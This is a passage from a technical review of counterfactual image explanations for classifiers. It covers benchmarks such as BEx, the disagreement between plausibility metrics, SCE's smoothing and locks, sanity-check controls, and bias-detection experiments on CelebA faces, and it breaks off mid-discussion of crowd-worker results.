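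The BEx benchmark uses synthetic images of black and white characters, and attributes such as font, rotation and scale describe each image completely. The images come from a modified version of Synbols, the generator that produced the letters for one of DiVE's tests.

BEx can correlate 6 or 10 attributes with one another at a level of 0.5 or 0.95, which gives four settings. If a character's font nearly always goes with its class, a classifier may use either, and a useful explainer should show which one it uses.

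The benchmark includes six explainers. DiVE, xGEMs, StylEx and Latent-CF were designed for use with a generator, while DiCE and Growing Spheres come from work on tabular data. A seventh entry, which has access to the correlated and causal attributes, is a reference for what an explainer could achieve. Explainers receive a latent code and a generator and return altered codes. This reduces a problem in earlier comparisons, where a better generator often accounted for much of a method's lead.

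Complete labels require simple images, so a method that separates font from rotation may not separate make-up from skin texture in a photograph. Also, none of the six explainers in BEx uses diffusion or flow models.

### Five implementations and every target class

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) point out that BEx uses a single synthetic dataset and does not examine every decision boundary. They tried to move images into every possible target class, using five existing implementations on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested six classifier architectures on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each target class.

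Three of the implementations search the latent space of a GAN. Min-Edit looks for a latent code that the classifier assigns to the target class, and C-Min-Edit adds a penalty for distance from the query image. PIECE changes the features of the query image that would be unusual in the target class. The other two implementations come from Alibi, a widely used software package. Alibi-CF is roughly the method of Wachter and colleagues and has no generator, while Alibi-Proto-CF adds an autoencoder and a prototype for each class.

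The success rate counts every attempt, including those that ran out of time. The "any target" column gives the share of images for which at least one target class worked.

| Implementation | MNIST success | MNIST, any target | CIFAR-10 success | MNIST IM1 (lower is better) | MNIST similarity to target class (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 3.31 | 0.56 |
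| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 3.03 | 0.57 |
| Alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 92% | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 66% | 1.08 | 0.14 |

The two MNIST success columns differ so much because some target classes are far harder to reach than others. PIECE turned 57% of the 4s into 9s, but only 33% of the 9s into 4s and 10% of the 7s into 0s. (The paper's text gives 0 to 7 as its example of a hard change, but its chart shows 31% for that direction.) Testing only the change from 4 to 9 would have made PIECE look twice as successful as it was on average.

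Kareem and colleagues attribute some failures to time limits, overly restrictive search settings, and bugs in the code rather than to the search methods themselves. Removing the timeouts raised PIECE's success rate at changing 4s to 9s from 57% to 78%. Alibi-CF failed almost completely on one MNIST network that the researchers had converted between software formats. If its success rate there was close to zero, it averaged about 73% over the other five networks, higher than C-Min-Edit's 69% average over all six. The ranking in the table therefore depends partly on a conversion problem.

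The methods were sometimes tested on different classifiers, because the Alibi methods needed one software framework and the GAN methods another. The researchers usually trained each network twice, once in each framework, and the accuracy of the two versions differed by up to about 5 percentage points.

Scoring only the successful attempts can make a method look better than it is. PIECE ties for the best MNIST score for similarity to the target class, but that average covers only the 27% of its attempts that worked.

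### When measures of realism disagree

The last two columns of the table are both meant to measure plausibility, but Alibi-Proto-CF is at the top of one ranking and the bottom of the other. The similarity column compares each counterfactual image with real images from the target class. Kareem and colleagues call this measure "implausibility", although they calculate it using structural similarity, so a higher value is better.

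The rank correlation between IM1 and this similarity was 0.014 across 22,877 MNIST images and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. If the two measured the same thing, the correlation would be strongly negative, because lower IM1 is better and higher similarity is better. The choice of measure can therefore change which explainer looks most realistic.

Kareem and colleagues propose an additional measure, Moran's I, which geographers use to test whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with $n$ pixels and average brightness $\bar{x}$, it is

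$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise. $W$ is the sum of all the weights. If bright pixels mostly lie next to bright ones and dark next to dark, the products are positive and $I$ approaches 1. In random noise, the products cancel out and $I$ is close to 0.

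In the paper's example, a handwritten 7 has a Moran's I of 0.72. Three methods turned it into a 3 with values between 0.69 and 0.73, but the version from Alibi-Proto-CF had a checkerboard pattern in one corner and a value of 0.45. Moran's I needs no generator or autoencoder, so using it to filter out images with this kind of damage takes little compute. IM1 did not detect the problem, since Alibi-Proto-CF had the best IM1 score on both datasets.

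But Moran's I measures smoothness, not realism. A blurred face scores higher than a sharp one, and a real photograph of gravel can score lower than either. The score also barely changes for adversarial examples. Independent noise with a tenth of the image's contrast raises the denominator by 1% and leaves the numerator almost unchanged on average, so the score for the 7 would fall only from 0.72 to about 0.71. The paper illustrates a score of −1 with perfectly alternating pixels, but when corners count as neighbours, each pixel inside a checkerboard touches four of its own colour and four of the other. A checkerboard the size of a digit image, 28 by 28 pixels, then scores −0.02, the same as noise.

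The study also provides little evidence about the image quality of current explainers, because its images are at most 32 by 32 pixels and none of its five methods uses diffusion. But the target class affects the scores of current explainers too. When Väth and colleagues replaced closely related ImageNet classes, such as cheetah and leopard, with distant ones, validity fell from 95% to 72% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 55% for Swin. The near-perfect ImageNet validity of MaskDiME and CLEAR was measured on pairs of similar classes, so it may not hold for arbitrary pairs.

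### Where the classifier enters the scores

Among the usual measures, only validity uses the classifier being explained, and it runs it only once per image, after all the changes are made. The others use pixel values or separate networks. Good scores on all of these measures, along with visual inspection, can show that an explainer produces realistic images that are close to the originals but that the classifier labels differently.

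Scores for counterfactual images cannot establish which visible change altered the label. Suppose one smile classifier responds only to the mouth, while another responds mostly to the hair and slightly to the mouth. An explainer that gave every face the same broad smile and longer hair could switch the label for both. The images and all their scores would be identical, even though the classifiers rely on different features. To find out whether an explainer can distinguish such classifiers, researchers have to test it on classifiers for which those features are already known.

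## Whether the image shows the classifier's reasons or the generator's correlations

A valid counterfactual image proves that the whole change to a particular picture makes this classifier give it a different label, but not that every visible part of the change mattered. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* defines a counterfactual as a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, "all else being equal". A generator seldom keeps all else equal. When it adds a smile, it may also lift the cheeks and narrow the eyes, and the new label is then the classifier's response to all three changes together.

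In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, a classifier chooses a trip based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity, and it chooses the beach on every hot day. Changing the input from a hot day and a friend who likes climbing to a mild day and a friend who likes reading changes the choice from the beach to the cinema. The change in temperature was enough to rule out the beach. There are only nine possible combinations of temperature and activity, so one can look up the cases where only one of the two changes. For images, one has to generate these cases, and the generator may be unable to change one feature without the other.

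### Two classifiers with nearly the same explanation

In the parabola example, a feature that the classifier ignored changed because the generator couldn't keep it constant. A linear case with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose that $x_1$ measures how far the corners of a mouth rise and $x_2$ how far the cheeks lift. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A linear classifier computes the weighted sum $w^T x$, which has to rise by 2 to change the label. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, the most plausible change $\delta$ solves

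$$\min_{\delta}\; \delta^T \Sigma^{-1} \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^T\delta = 2, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The quantity $\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is small for changes that follow the correlation in the data and large for changes that go against it. At the minimum, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ must be a multiple of $w$, so $\delta$ is a multiple of $\Sigma w$. The constraint fixes its length:

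$$\delta = \frac{2\,\Sigma w}{w^T \Sigma w}$$

If the generator is linear, $G(z) = Jz$, and the latent variables are independent with variance 1, then $\Sigma = JJ^T$. The shortest move in latent space that raises the sum by 2 then produces the same $\delta$.

| Classifier | Most plausible change | Smallest change, ignoring plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the mouth, $w = (1, 0)$ | (2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
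| Uses only the cheeks, $w = (0, 1)$ | (1.6, 2) | (0, 2) |

The two classifiers share no features, but the cosine between their most plausible changes is $6.4/6.56 = 0.976$, an angle of about 13 degrees. A viewer would see a smile with lifted cheeks in both cases. For a correlation $\rho$, the cosine is $2\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, which is 0.8 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.999 at $\rho = 0.95$.

Checking the image with a second classifier helps little. The image made for the mouth classifier raises the cheek classifier's sum by 1.6, which is 80% of the increase required to flip its label. A slightly larger change would flip both labels, and the two classifiers would appear to share a reason.

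The formula is familiar from brain imaging. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a linear model's weights, which extract a signal from the data, from its pattern, which describes how the data vary with that signal. For a single output, the pattern is $\Sigma w/(w^T\Sigma w)$, so the most plausible change is twice the pattern. The paper recommends patterns for finding where in the brain a signal appears. The generated image shows the pattern, but someone who wants to know what a classifier uses needs the weights.

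Conversely, the classifier can use a feature that the counterfactual image does not change. Suppose the brightness of the mouth area is the smile signal plus the lighting, while the brightness of the wall behind is the lighting alone. A classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the wall from the mouth, with $w = (1, -1)$. If the signal and the lighting are independent and both have variance 1, then $\Sigma w = (1, 0)$, and the most plausible change is $(2, 0)$. The wall stays the same in the counterfactual image, although darkening it by 2 would also flip the label.

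For uncorrelated features with equal variance, $\Sigma$ drops out and the change is in the direction of the classifier's weights. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method. If the data are normally distributed with no correlations and the generator and decision boundary are linear, the best causal factor points along the classifier's weights. Photographs of faces are far from meeting these conditions.

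### Changing one feature alone

The obvious remedy is to change one feature and hold the other fixed. In the example, raising only the mouth by 2 flips the mouth classifier but doesn't affect the cheek classifier, so the test shows which feature each classifier uses.

The isolated change produces a less plausible face. If the data are normally distributed and the query image is an average face, a face at $(2, 0)$ is about 35 times less likely than one at $(2, 1.6)$. At a correlation of 0.95, the same change produces a face about 110 million times less likely than the plausible alternative. The training data would contain practically no such faces, so the classifier's output there is an extrapolation and may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

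O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that an aspect of the data helps explain a classifier if changing it, with the other aspects fixed, changes the output. But they consider the result meaningful only if the new combination occurs naturally. Their example of a meaningless result is telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. When two features always occur together, no image can change one alone and still show a natural combination.

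When the correlation is moderate, real photographs of the rare combination exist, and one can run the classifier on them without using a generator. One can also train the generator on a different collection in which the features vary more freely. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that any dataset can be used, and that the explanation then covers the aspects of that dataset to which the classifier responds. When the correlation is nearly perfect, I would trust neither the plausible image nor the isolated change on its own, because the plausible image doesn't show which feature the classifier relied on, and the isolated change tests the classifier on unfamiliar input.

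### Features the generator cannot draw

If a generator never varies a feature, that feature has zero variance and the formula assigns it no change. Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to the mouth and to a tag in the corner of the photograph, $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the two are uncorrelated. A generator that can draw both changes each by 2, but one that cannot alter the tag must change the mouth by 4. The viewer then sees an exaggerated smile and no change to the tag, and may conclude that the classifier requires a very broad smile. If the classifier used only the tag, the search would fail, which would at least alert the viewer to a problem.

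O'Shaughnessy and colleagues relate the same danger to the generator's capacity. A generator that is too small weakens the explanation, whereas extra capacity only lengthens training. They suggest using the mutual information between the causal factors and the classifier's output as a certificate. A high value means the factors account for most of the classifier's behavior, and a low one suggests that the classifier responds to something the generator has not captured. Most explainers have no comparable measure, although comparing the classifier's scores for a photograph and its reconstruction gives a rough one.

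### Adversarial directions on the data manifold

Another invented example shows how erratic variation along the data manifold can mislead a search. In a smooth series of realistic faces indexed by $t$, the classifier's unbounded output is

$$a(t) = t + 0.1\sin(100t)$$

The label is "smiling" when $a$ is positive. The broad trend has a slope of 1, but the ripple makes the slope swing between −9 and 11, so the gradient at any one point reflects mostly the ripple. For a query at $t = -0.08$, the trend alone would change the label at $t = 0$. With the ripple, the label changes at $t = -0.057$ and changes back at $t = -0.035$. A search for the smallest change stops between these two points, on a realistic face that is labeled "smiling" only because of the ripple.

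Stutz, Hein and Schiele reported in 2019 that adversarial examples exist on the data manifold. Bender and colleagues cite this result, and their own experiments suggest that the problem is common. They distilled a copy of the classifier by training a new network, with different starting weights, to reproduce its outputs. They then measured how many successful counterfactual images also flipped the copy's label. They tested DiME and FastDiME, which both use a diffusion model to stay on the data manifold. For smiling faces with an added copyright tag, DiME flipped the original classifier's label for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those also flipped the copy's label. For FastDiME, the figures were 57.5% and 14.8%.

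### Many valid images, some of them unjustified

Even a classifier without ripples usually allows many counterfactual images for one photograph. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, the answer is the mountains when the day is mild and a friend likes climbing. Changing the day to hot or freezing, or the friend's activity to reading or skiing, changes the answer. All four explanations are valid and each changes only one input, so closeness alone does not favour any of them.

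Changes that flip a classifier's decision differ in how far they generalise. Suppose a classifier chooses the mountains for a climber, but would not if the day were hot or freezing. A hot day rules out the mountains whatever the activity, which Amgoud and Cooper call strong validity. A freezing day rules them out for a climber but not for a skier, so that change has only weak validity, meaning that it works for this particular input. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can guarantee strong validity if it must always return an answer and may use only values that differ from the input's. An explainer that produces an image for every query will therefore sometimes show a change that works only in combination with the rest of that picture. For example, adding a smile might change the classifier's decision for one face but not for another.

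Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, made another distinction, between justified and unjustified counterfactuals. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the new class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket with no such example, where the label is an artefact of how the classifier fills in gaps between the data. Counterfactuals in the pocket between −0.057 and −0.035 are unjustified, provided that no training example lies inside it and no other route leads out.

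This test is harder to apply to images. One could follow a path through latent space from the counterfactual image to real members of the target class and run the classifier along the way, but one failed path doesn't prove that every path fails. The criterion also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. In the linear example, every point beyond the boundary connects to real data, so the misleading change to both mouth and cheeks counts as justified.

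### How the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer works

The fullest reply to these problems so far is the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2025. They argue that a low-quality image that correctly reveals the features a classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that does not. SCE keeps the diffusion model of earlier explainers and adds protection against ripples and a way to find several explanations:

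1. Train a smooth copy of the classifier.
2. Add noise to the current image, denoise it with the diffusion model and give the result to the copy. Follow the copy's gradient back through the denoising steps and adjust the image.
3. Block any change that an earlier counterfactual image has already used.
4. Reset the regions that need not differ to the query image's own pixels, and repaint so that the parts fit together.
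5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier's output passes a set threshold.
6. Start again from the query image to find the next counterfactual.

Ideally, one would smooth the classifier's gradient directly by averaging it over nearby images. In the ripple example, averaging over one full wave leaves a slope of 1 everywhere. Averaging takes too much computation for a large network, so Bender and colleagues train the copy on inputs and labels that discourage ripples, including adversarially altered images, blends of two images and softened labels. They also replace the network's activation functions with smoother ones.

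ACE repaints once, after its search finishes, and the repainting can undo part of what the search achieved. SCE repaints at every step, so it searches only among images that differ from the query in a few regions.

The blocking rule, which Bender and colleagues call a lock, applies to both the latent code and the pixels. In their illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first counterfactual image removes the bow tie, so the second has to keep the bow tie and removes the hat instead. Finally, SCE groups similar changes across the dataset and lists the groups with the largest changes first. In the experiments, SCE produced only one or two images per photograph.

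Locks can be a crude version of the single-feature test. If the first image changed only the hair and the second flips the label with the hair locked, the classifier must respond to something else as well. In the hair-colour task, SCE flipped the label either by changing the colour or by altering features associated with men and women. But the lock separates features only if the first image did not change both. Smoothing doesn't help with this, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and averaging leaves it unchanged. In the mouth-and-cheeks example, the smoothed search would still start towards $(2, 1.6)$.

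### Tests with known features

Bender and colleagues tested SCE on data for which they knew, at least partly, what the classifier used. The clearest case is a synthetic dataset called Square. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and the images differ only in the square's brightness, the background's brightness and the square's two coordinates. The correct label depends on the square's brightness. In the training data, the background's brightness nearly always agrees with the square's, and the classifier learns to use the background because it covers more pixels.

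A faithful explainer should therefore change the background. Bender and colleagues measured how often the dominant feature changed in successful counterfactual images, as a percentage of how often it truly dominates the classifier's response. The ideal score is 100, and higher scores are not better. SCE scored 103.9, ACE 36.7, FastDiME 7.4 and DiME 0, so the three older methods mostly failed to show the feature the classifier relied on. On the other datasets, SCE's lead was small or absent. For tagged faces, FastDiME scored 86.6 and SCE 81.7. For tissue samples, FastDiME scored 64.5 and SCE 64.8.

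The tissue samples come from the Camelyon17 collection. Bender and colleagues selected images from it so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They had to use an oracle classifier to identify the features in these images. Only the Square dataset gives direct access to all the true features, though the researchers also knew where the tag was in the tagged faces.

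The paper reports agreement with the distilled copy as a share of successful flips only, which can flatter a method that rarely succeeds. ACE scores 100% on Square, but it flipped only 3.4% of the labels. Multiplying the two rates gives the percentage of all attempts that flipped both the original and the copy:

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 |
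| Blond hair | 41 | 59 | 39 | 89 |
| Smiling, with tag (ResNet) | 19 | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Smiling, with tag (vision transformer) | 32 | 14 | 8 | 42 |
| Square | 3 | 9 | 9 | 96 |
| Tissue samples | 16 | 41 | 47 | 53 |

SCE ranks last on the easiest task, ordinary smiling, and first on the other five. Its lead is large on three of those and modest on the other two, the vision transformer and the tissue samples.

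Removing one part of SCE at a time on Square shows what each contributes. All figures are percentages except the dominant-feature and diversity scores:

| Version | Labels flipped | Flips shared by the copy | Dominant-feature score | Diversity | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCE | 100 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| No sparsity or repainting | 100 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
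| No smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| No locks | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Without smoothing, the search rarely reaches the boundary. Removing the repainting also destroys diversity, probably because the locks act on pixels through the repainting step.

### Repairing the classifier

The last column of the table comes from a different kind of test. If an explanation reveals a flaw, someone should be able to use it to fix the classifier. Bender and colleagues simulate this with a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation. An explainer produces counterfactual images, a simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task proposes corrections to the training data, and the classifier trains again on the corrected data. They then measure accuracy on test images without the artificial correlation:

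$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

If the repair raises a classifier's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gain is 50%, because the error rate has halved. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier less accurate.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, with tag (ResNet) | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
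| Smiling, with tag (vision transformer) | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Square | 0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Tissue samples | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

SCE has the largest gain on all four. The repair removes most errors on Square and on the tagged faces with a ResNet, but leaves 78% of the errors on the tissue samples, the only medical task.

A large gain shows that the images were useful training data, but it doesn't establish that they display the classifier's reasons. Images of squares on randomly altered backgrounds, with correct labels, would also break the link between background and label, and making them requires no knowledge of the classifier. The experiment would be more convincing with such images as a baseline.

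In January 2026, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, from the same group, reported new measurements on Square, using a ResNet trained from scratch instead of a pretrained one. SCE flipped both the classifier and a distilled copy in only 36.0% of attempts, compared with 96% in the earlier experiment, yet its gain was still 88.8%. The paper's own method, DiDAE, flipped both in 17.5% of attempts and still achieved a gain of 82.6% when it was given the true features. Repair evidently works even when only a minority of attempts flip both models. The drop from 96% to 36% also suggests that SCE's fidelity score depends heavily on how the classifier was trained, although the new figures come from a different set-up.

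Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-implemented several repair methods under harder conditions, with little data and a strong false correlation that also affected the validation images. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalisation most consistently and was the only method compared that did not need labels marking which images contained the misleading feature. Bender worked on both the method and the comparison, so a replication by another group would strengthen the result. Delzer and Bender also warn that choosing a model or its settings becomes unreliable when the validation set contains so few counterexamples to the false correlation.

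### Does a smoothed copy explain the original?

SCE uses its copy of the classifier to choose how to change the image and the original classifier to determine when to stop. Every successful image therefore changes the original classifier's prediction. Validity describes the original classifier's behavior, but the copy determines which visible features change.

SCE's use of a copy matters if the copy and the original classifier rely on different features. Training on adversarially altered images may push the copy, like DVCE's robust classifier, towards features that people can see. If the original responds to a fine texture and the copy relies more on shape, the search will change the shape until the original's prediction happens to change too. SCE still has an advantage over DVCE because its copy learns from the outputs of the classifier under study, while DVCE's second classifier learned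 its task independently.

The fidelity score cannot establish whether an image shows the classifier's reasons or the generator's correlations. An image counts as faithful if another distilled copy of the classifier also changes its label, so a real peculiarity of the original that distillation fails to reproduce counts as adversarial. The score may also favour SCE, which searches on one distilled copy and is tested on another. If distillation smooths away the same features both times, the two copies will agree on images that the original treats differently.

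Whether to ignore a ripple also depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know the classifier's general strategy should smooth it out. But the ripple is part of the deployed classifier, and it determines the label for someone whose photograph falls inside a pocket. The best evidence that the copy preserves the main strategy is the Square results, where SCE correctly changed the background. However, they come from one dataset with four features, and the strategy covers most of the image. A strategy based on a few pixels would be a harder test of whether smoothing removes features that the explanation should show.

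### Control tests

An explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps in 2018. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes the test as replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and comparing the maps before and after each step. They devised it because some maps look sensible by tracing the edges in the picture, whatever the network computes.

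A second version of the test trains one network on correct labels and another on random ones. The second network has learned nothing general about the classes, so explanations of its predictions should be uninformative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that several saliency methods, including guided backpropagation and methods that multiply the gradient by the image, still outlined the digit 0 for such a network. The risk is greater with a generator, because it can draw a convincing 0 without any classifier.

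These tests have limits. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) points out that a method can score well by adding random noise to its explanations, since noisy maps differ after any change. Randomising only the top layers also leaves parts of the network's behaviour nearly intact, so some similarity between the maps is justified. Diffusion explainers add random noise to the query image before they edit it, so two runs on the same classifier can give different images. A fair test would have to show that changing the classifier alters the image more than changing the noise does.

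In 2023, Väth and colleagues ran the most extensive control test of diffusion explainers, using the same diffusion model to make 92,400 images for seven classifiers. One classifier had random weights, and the recognisable features in its images came from DVCE's second classifier. Without the second classifier, the average LPIPS distance from the query image was about 0.22 for the random network and 0.25 for ConvNeXt, an accurate classifier. Adding and removing noise with meaningless guidance therefore changed the photographs almost as much as doing so with guidance from a trained classifier. Much of the difference between a query image and its counterfactual may be unrelated to the classifier, and a viewer cannot tell which part. This should be less of a problem for newer methods that copy the query's pixels outside a mask.

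A random network is also too easy a control in one respect. It assigned none of its images to the target class, so an explainer that discards invalid images would pass by returning nothing. Images made without a classifier are a more demanding comparison. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) provides such images, though they were not intended as a control. Its method is trained on two sets of brain scans, one with tumours and one without, and divides each scan's latent code into a part that both sets share and a part specific to one set. One auxiliary network is trained to identify a scan's set from the shared part, and others are trained to predict the specific part from the shared part. The method is trained against these networks until they perform badly. Swapping the specific parts of two scans then adds or removes a tumour.

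He and Gori ran a separately trained classifier on the results and compared them with images from explainers that do use a classifier:

| Method | Uses a classifier | Label flipped, tumour added | Label flipped, tumour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Gori | No | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| ACE | Yes | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | Yes | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | Yes | 90.5% | 69.6% |

The images made without using the classifier flipped its label about as often as ACE's did, and they were more realistic by FID. When He and Gori blended gradually from one scan to the other, the classifier's score changed smoothly, much as it does across a series from progressive exaggeration. Images can therefore have high validity, realism and a smooth progression without containing any information about the classifier they supposedly explain.

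He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, because it makes their images less sensitive to the classifier's biases. That is reasonable for studying tumours, but it makes the images unsuitable for finding out whether a particular classifier is biased, since a classifier that used the tumour and one that used a scanner artefact would receive identical explanations. They acknowledge that their method, like other recent ones, cannot identify the true underlying factors or discover causes without strong assumptions, and that this is generally impossible from observational images alone.

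The most direct control is to explain two classifiers that use different, known features with the same generator, trained on data in which those features are correlated. For the tagged faces, this would mean adding a second classifier that uses only the mouth. If the explainer changes the tag for both classifiers, the change comes from the generator. If it changes the tag only for the classifier that uses it, the image contains information about that classifier's reasons. Bender and colleagues explained a ResNet and a vision transformer on these faces, but they trained both on the tagged data, so their comparison lacks a classifier that ignores the tag.

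## Whether the images help to find a classifier's flaws

People who build or audit classifiers use counterfactual images mainly to look for flaws, such as a classifier that predicts a disease from the patient's sex. Sometimes they want to check an attribute they already suspect, and sometimes they suspect none and hope to find one by looking at the images. Finding an unsuspected attribute is harder, because nobody can train an oracle classifier for an attribute that nobody has thought of. Most experiments so far cover only attributes that were already suspected.

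### A hair-colour classifier that learned gender

In 2018, Joshi and colleagues ran an experiment close to the control test described above. They used a single generator and two classifiers with a known difference, both of which distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA faces. They trained the comparison classifier on all faces with either hair colour. They trained the biased classifier only on black-haired men and blond women, so it could separate the two classes by gender alone.

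If the biased classifier relies on gender, a search that changes its hair-colour label should often change the person's apparent gender too. To count these cases, the researchers trained an oracle classifier $g$ for gender. They call a hair-colour classifier confounded if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(x'_i) \neq a_i\big] > \delta$$

where $a_i$ is the gender label of the $i$-th face, $x'_i$ is its counterfactual image and $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. (The printed formula divides by the number of faces a second time, but the reported values are simple shares.)

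An oracle that often mistook blond men for women would distort this count, because it would register a change of gender when only a man's hair had turned blond. The researchers therefore adjusted the oracle until each of its two error rates, 0.3% and 1.8%, was the same for both hair colours. These rates are for real photographs, and the oracle may make more mistakes on the autoencoder's blurred faces.

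The oracle detected a change of gender in 43.2% of the images for the biased classifier and 17.0% for the comparison classifier. (The caption of one figure swaps the two classifiers, but the text and tables agree with each other.) The results differ greatly between groups:

| Query images | Comparison classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
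| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The result is clearest for blond women, whose images changed gender ten times as often under the biased classifier as under the comparison classifier. The rate for black-haired men is harder to interpret, because nearly half of their images changed gender even under the comparison classifier.

CelebA's own imbalance could explain this. One can calculate the share of men for each hair color from the averages in the paper. Across all black-haired faces, the comparison classifier's rate is 24.3%. If $m$ is the share of men among these faces, then $0.455m + 0.016(1-m) = 0.243$, which gives $m \approx 0.52$. The same calculation for blond faces gives 0.06. Because the training photographs include very few blond men, a generator that turns a man's hair blond may well draw a woman. The photographs include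 many black-haired women, so the generator can darken a woman's hair without changing her gender.

However, the comparison classifier learned from the same unbalanced photographs and may itself use gender as a weak cue, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

A confounding rate for one classifier therefore means little on its own. A threshold of 0.1 would flag both classifiers, while 0.2 would flag only the biased one, and the paper gives no rule for choosing a threshold. The difference between the two rates is more informative because both classifiers use the same generator. A developer with only one classifier would have to train a second one on balanced data to make this comparison.

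The developer would also need gender labels to train the oracle, and could use those labels to compare the classifier's errors on real photographs of men and women without generating any images. In this experiment, ordinary accuracy already pointed to a problem, since the biased classifier scored 91.6% and the other scored 99.3% on the same validation images. Unlike an error rate, the counterfactual images show what changes along with the label.

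### A smile classifier that learned gender

Singla and colleagues used the same measure in 2019 to test progressive exaggeration. They trained a biased classifier on faces in which everyone who smiled was a man, and a second classifier on faces balanced by gender.

| Requested change | Biased classifier: gender changed | Biased classifier: images of men | Balanced classifier: gender changed | Balanced classifier: images of men |
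|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "smiling" | 12% | 52% | 7% | 48% |
| To "not smiling" | 35% | 18% | 8% | 47% |

The bias is obvious only when the explainer removed a smile: the oracle classified 82% of the resulting faces as women. When the explainer added a smile, gender changed in only 12% of the images, five percentage points more than for the balanced classifier. The paper's statement that most images for the biased classifier showed women is therefore true only when the target was "not smiling".

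These figures depend on the generators as well as the classifiers. Progressive exaggeration trains a separate generator for each classifier, whereas both classifiers in the hair-colour experiment shared one. Singla and colleagues warn that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias, so comparing the figures isolates the effect of the classifier only if both generators were trained on the same faces.

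The weaker effect would be difficult to find by looking through examples. Suppose a developer examines 20 faces to which the explainer has added a smile. If gender changes independently in each face at the rates above, the chance of seeing at least one change is $1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 92\%$ for the biased classifier and $1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 77\%$ for the balanced one, so seeing one hardly helps to tell the two classifiers apart.

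The usual approximation for the number of images needed per classifier is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the 5% significance level. To distinguish 12% from 7%, one needs about 535 images for each classifier. For 35% and 8%, about 33 are enough. An oracle can easily count changes in hundreds of images, but a person browsing examples will probably look at far fewer.

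### What crowd workers noticed

An oracle can detect a change of gender that people overlook. Singla and colleagues therefore showed their images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked eight workers each question and used the majority answer.

The first two tasks tested whether workers could see the intended change. In the first, they saw two generated versions of a face and chose the one that looked younger or was smiling more. For pairs from opposite ends of the series, they were right 94% of the time for age and 89.5% for smiling. For other pairs, which could be much more alike, they were right 73% and 66% of the time. In the second task, they chose which of four attributes was changing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They recognised 99% of the changes in smile, 87% in beard, 72% in age and 50% in fringe.

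The third task was about bias. Workers saw explanations of the biased and the balanced smile classifier, for 200 query images each, and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. The paper reports an accuracy of 93.75% under the heading "bias detection", which sounds like a great success. But it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers:

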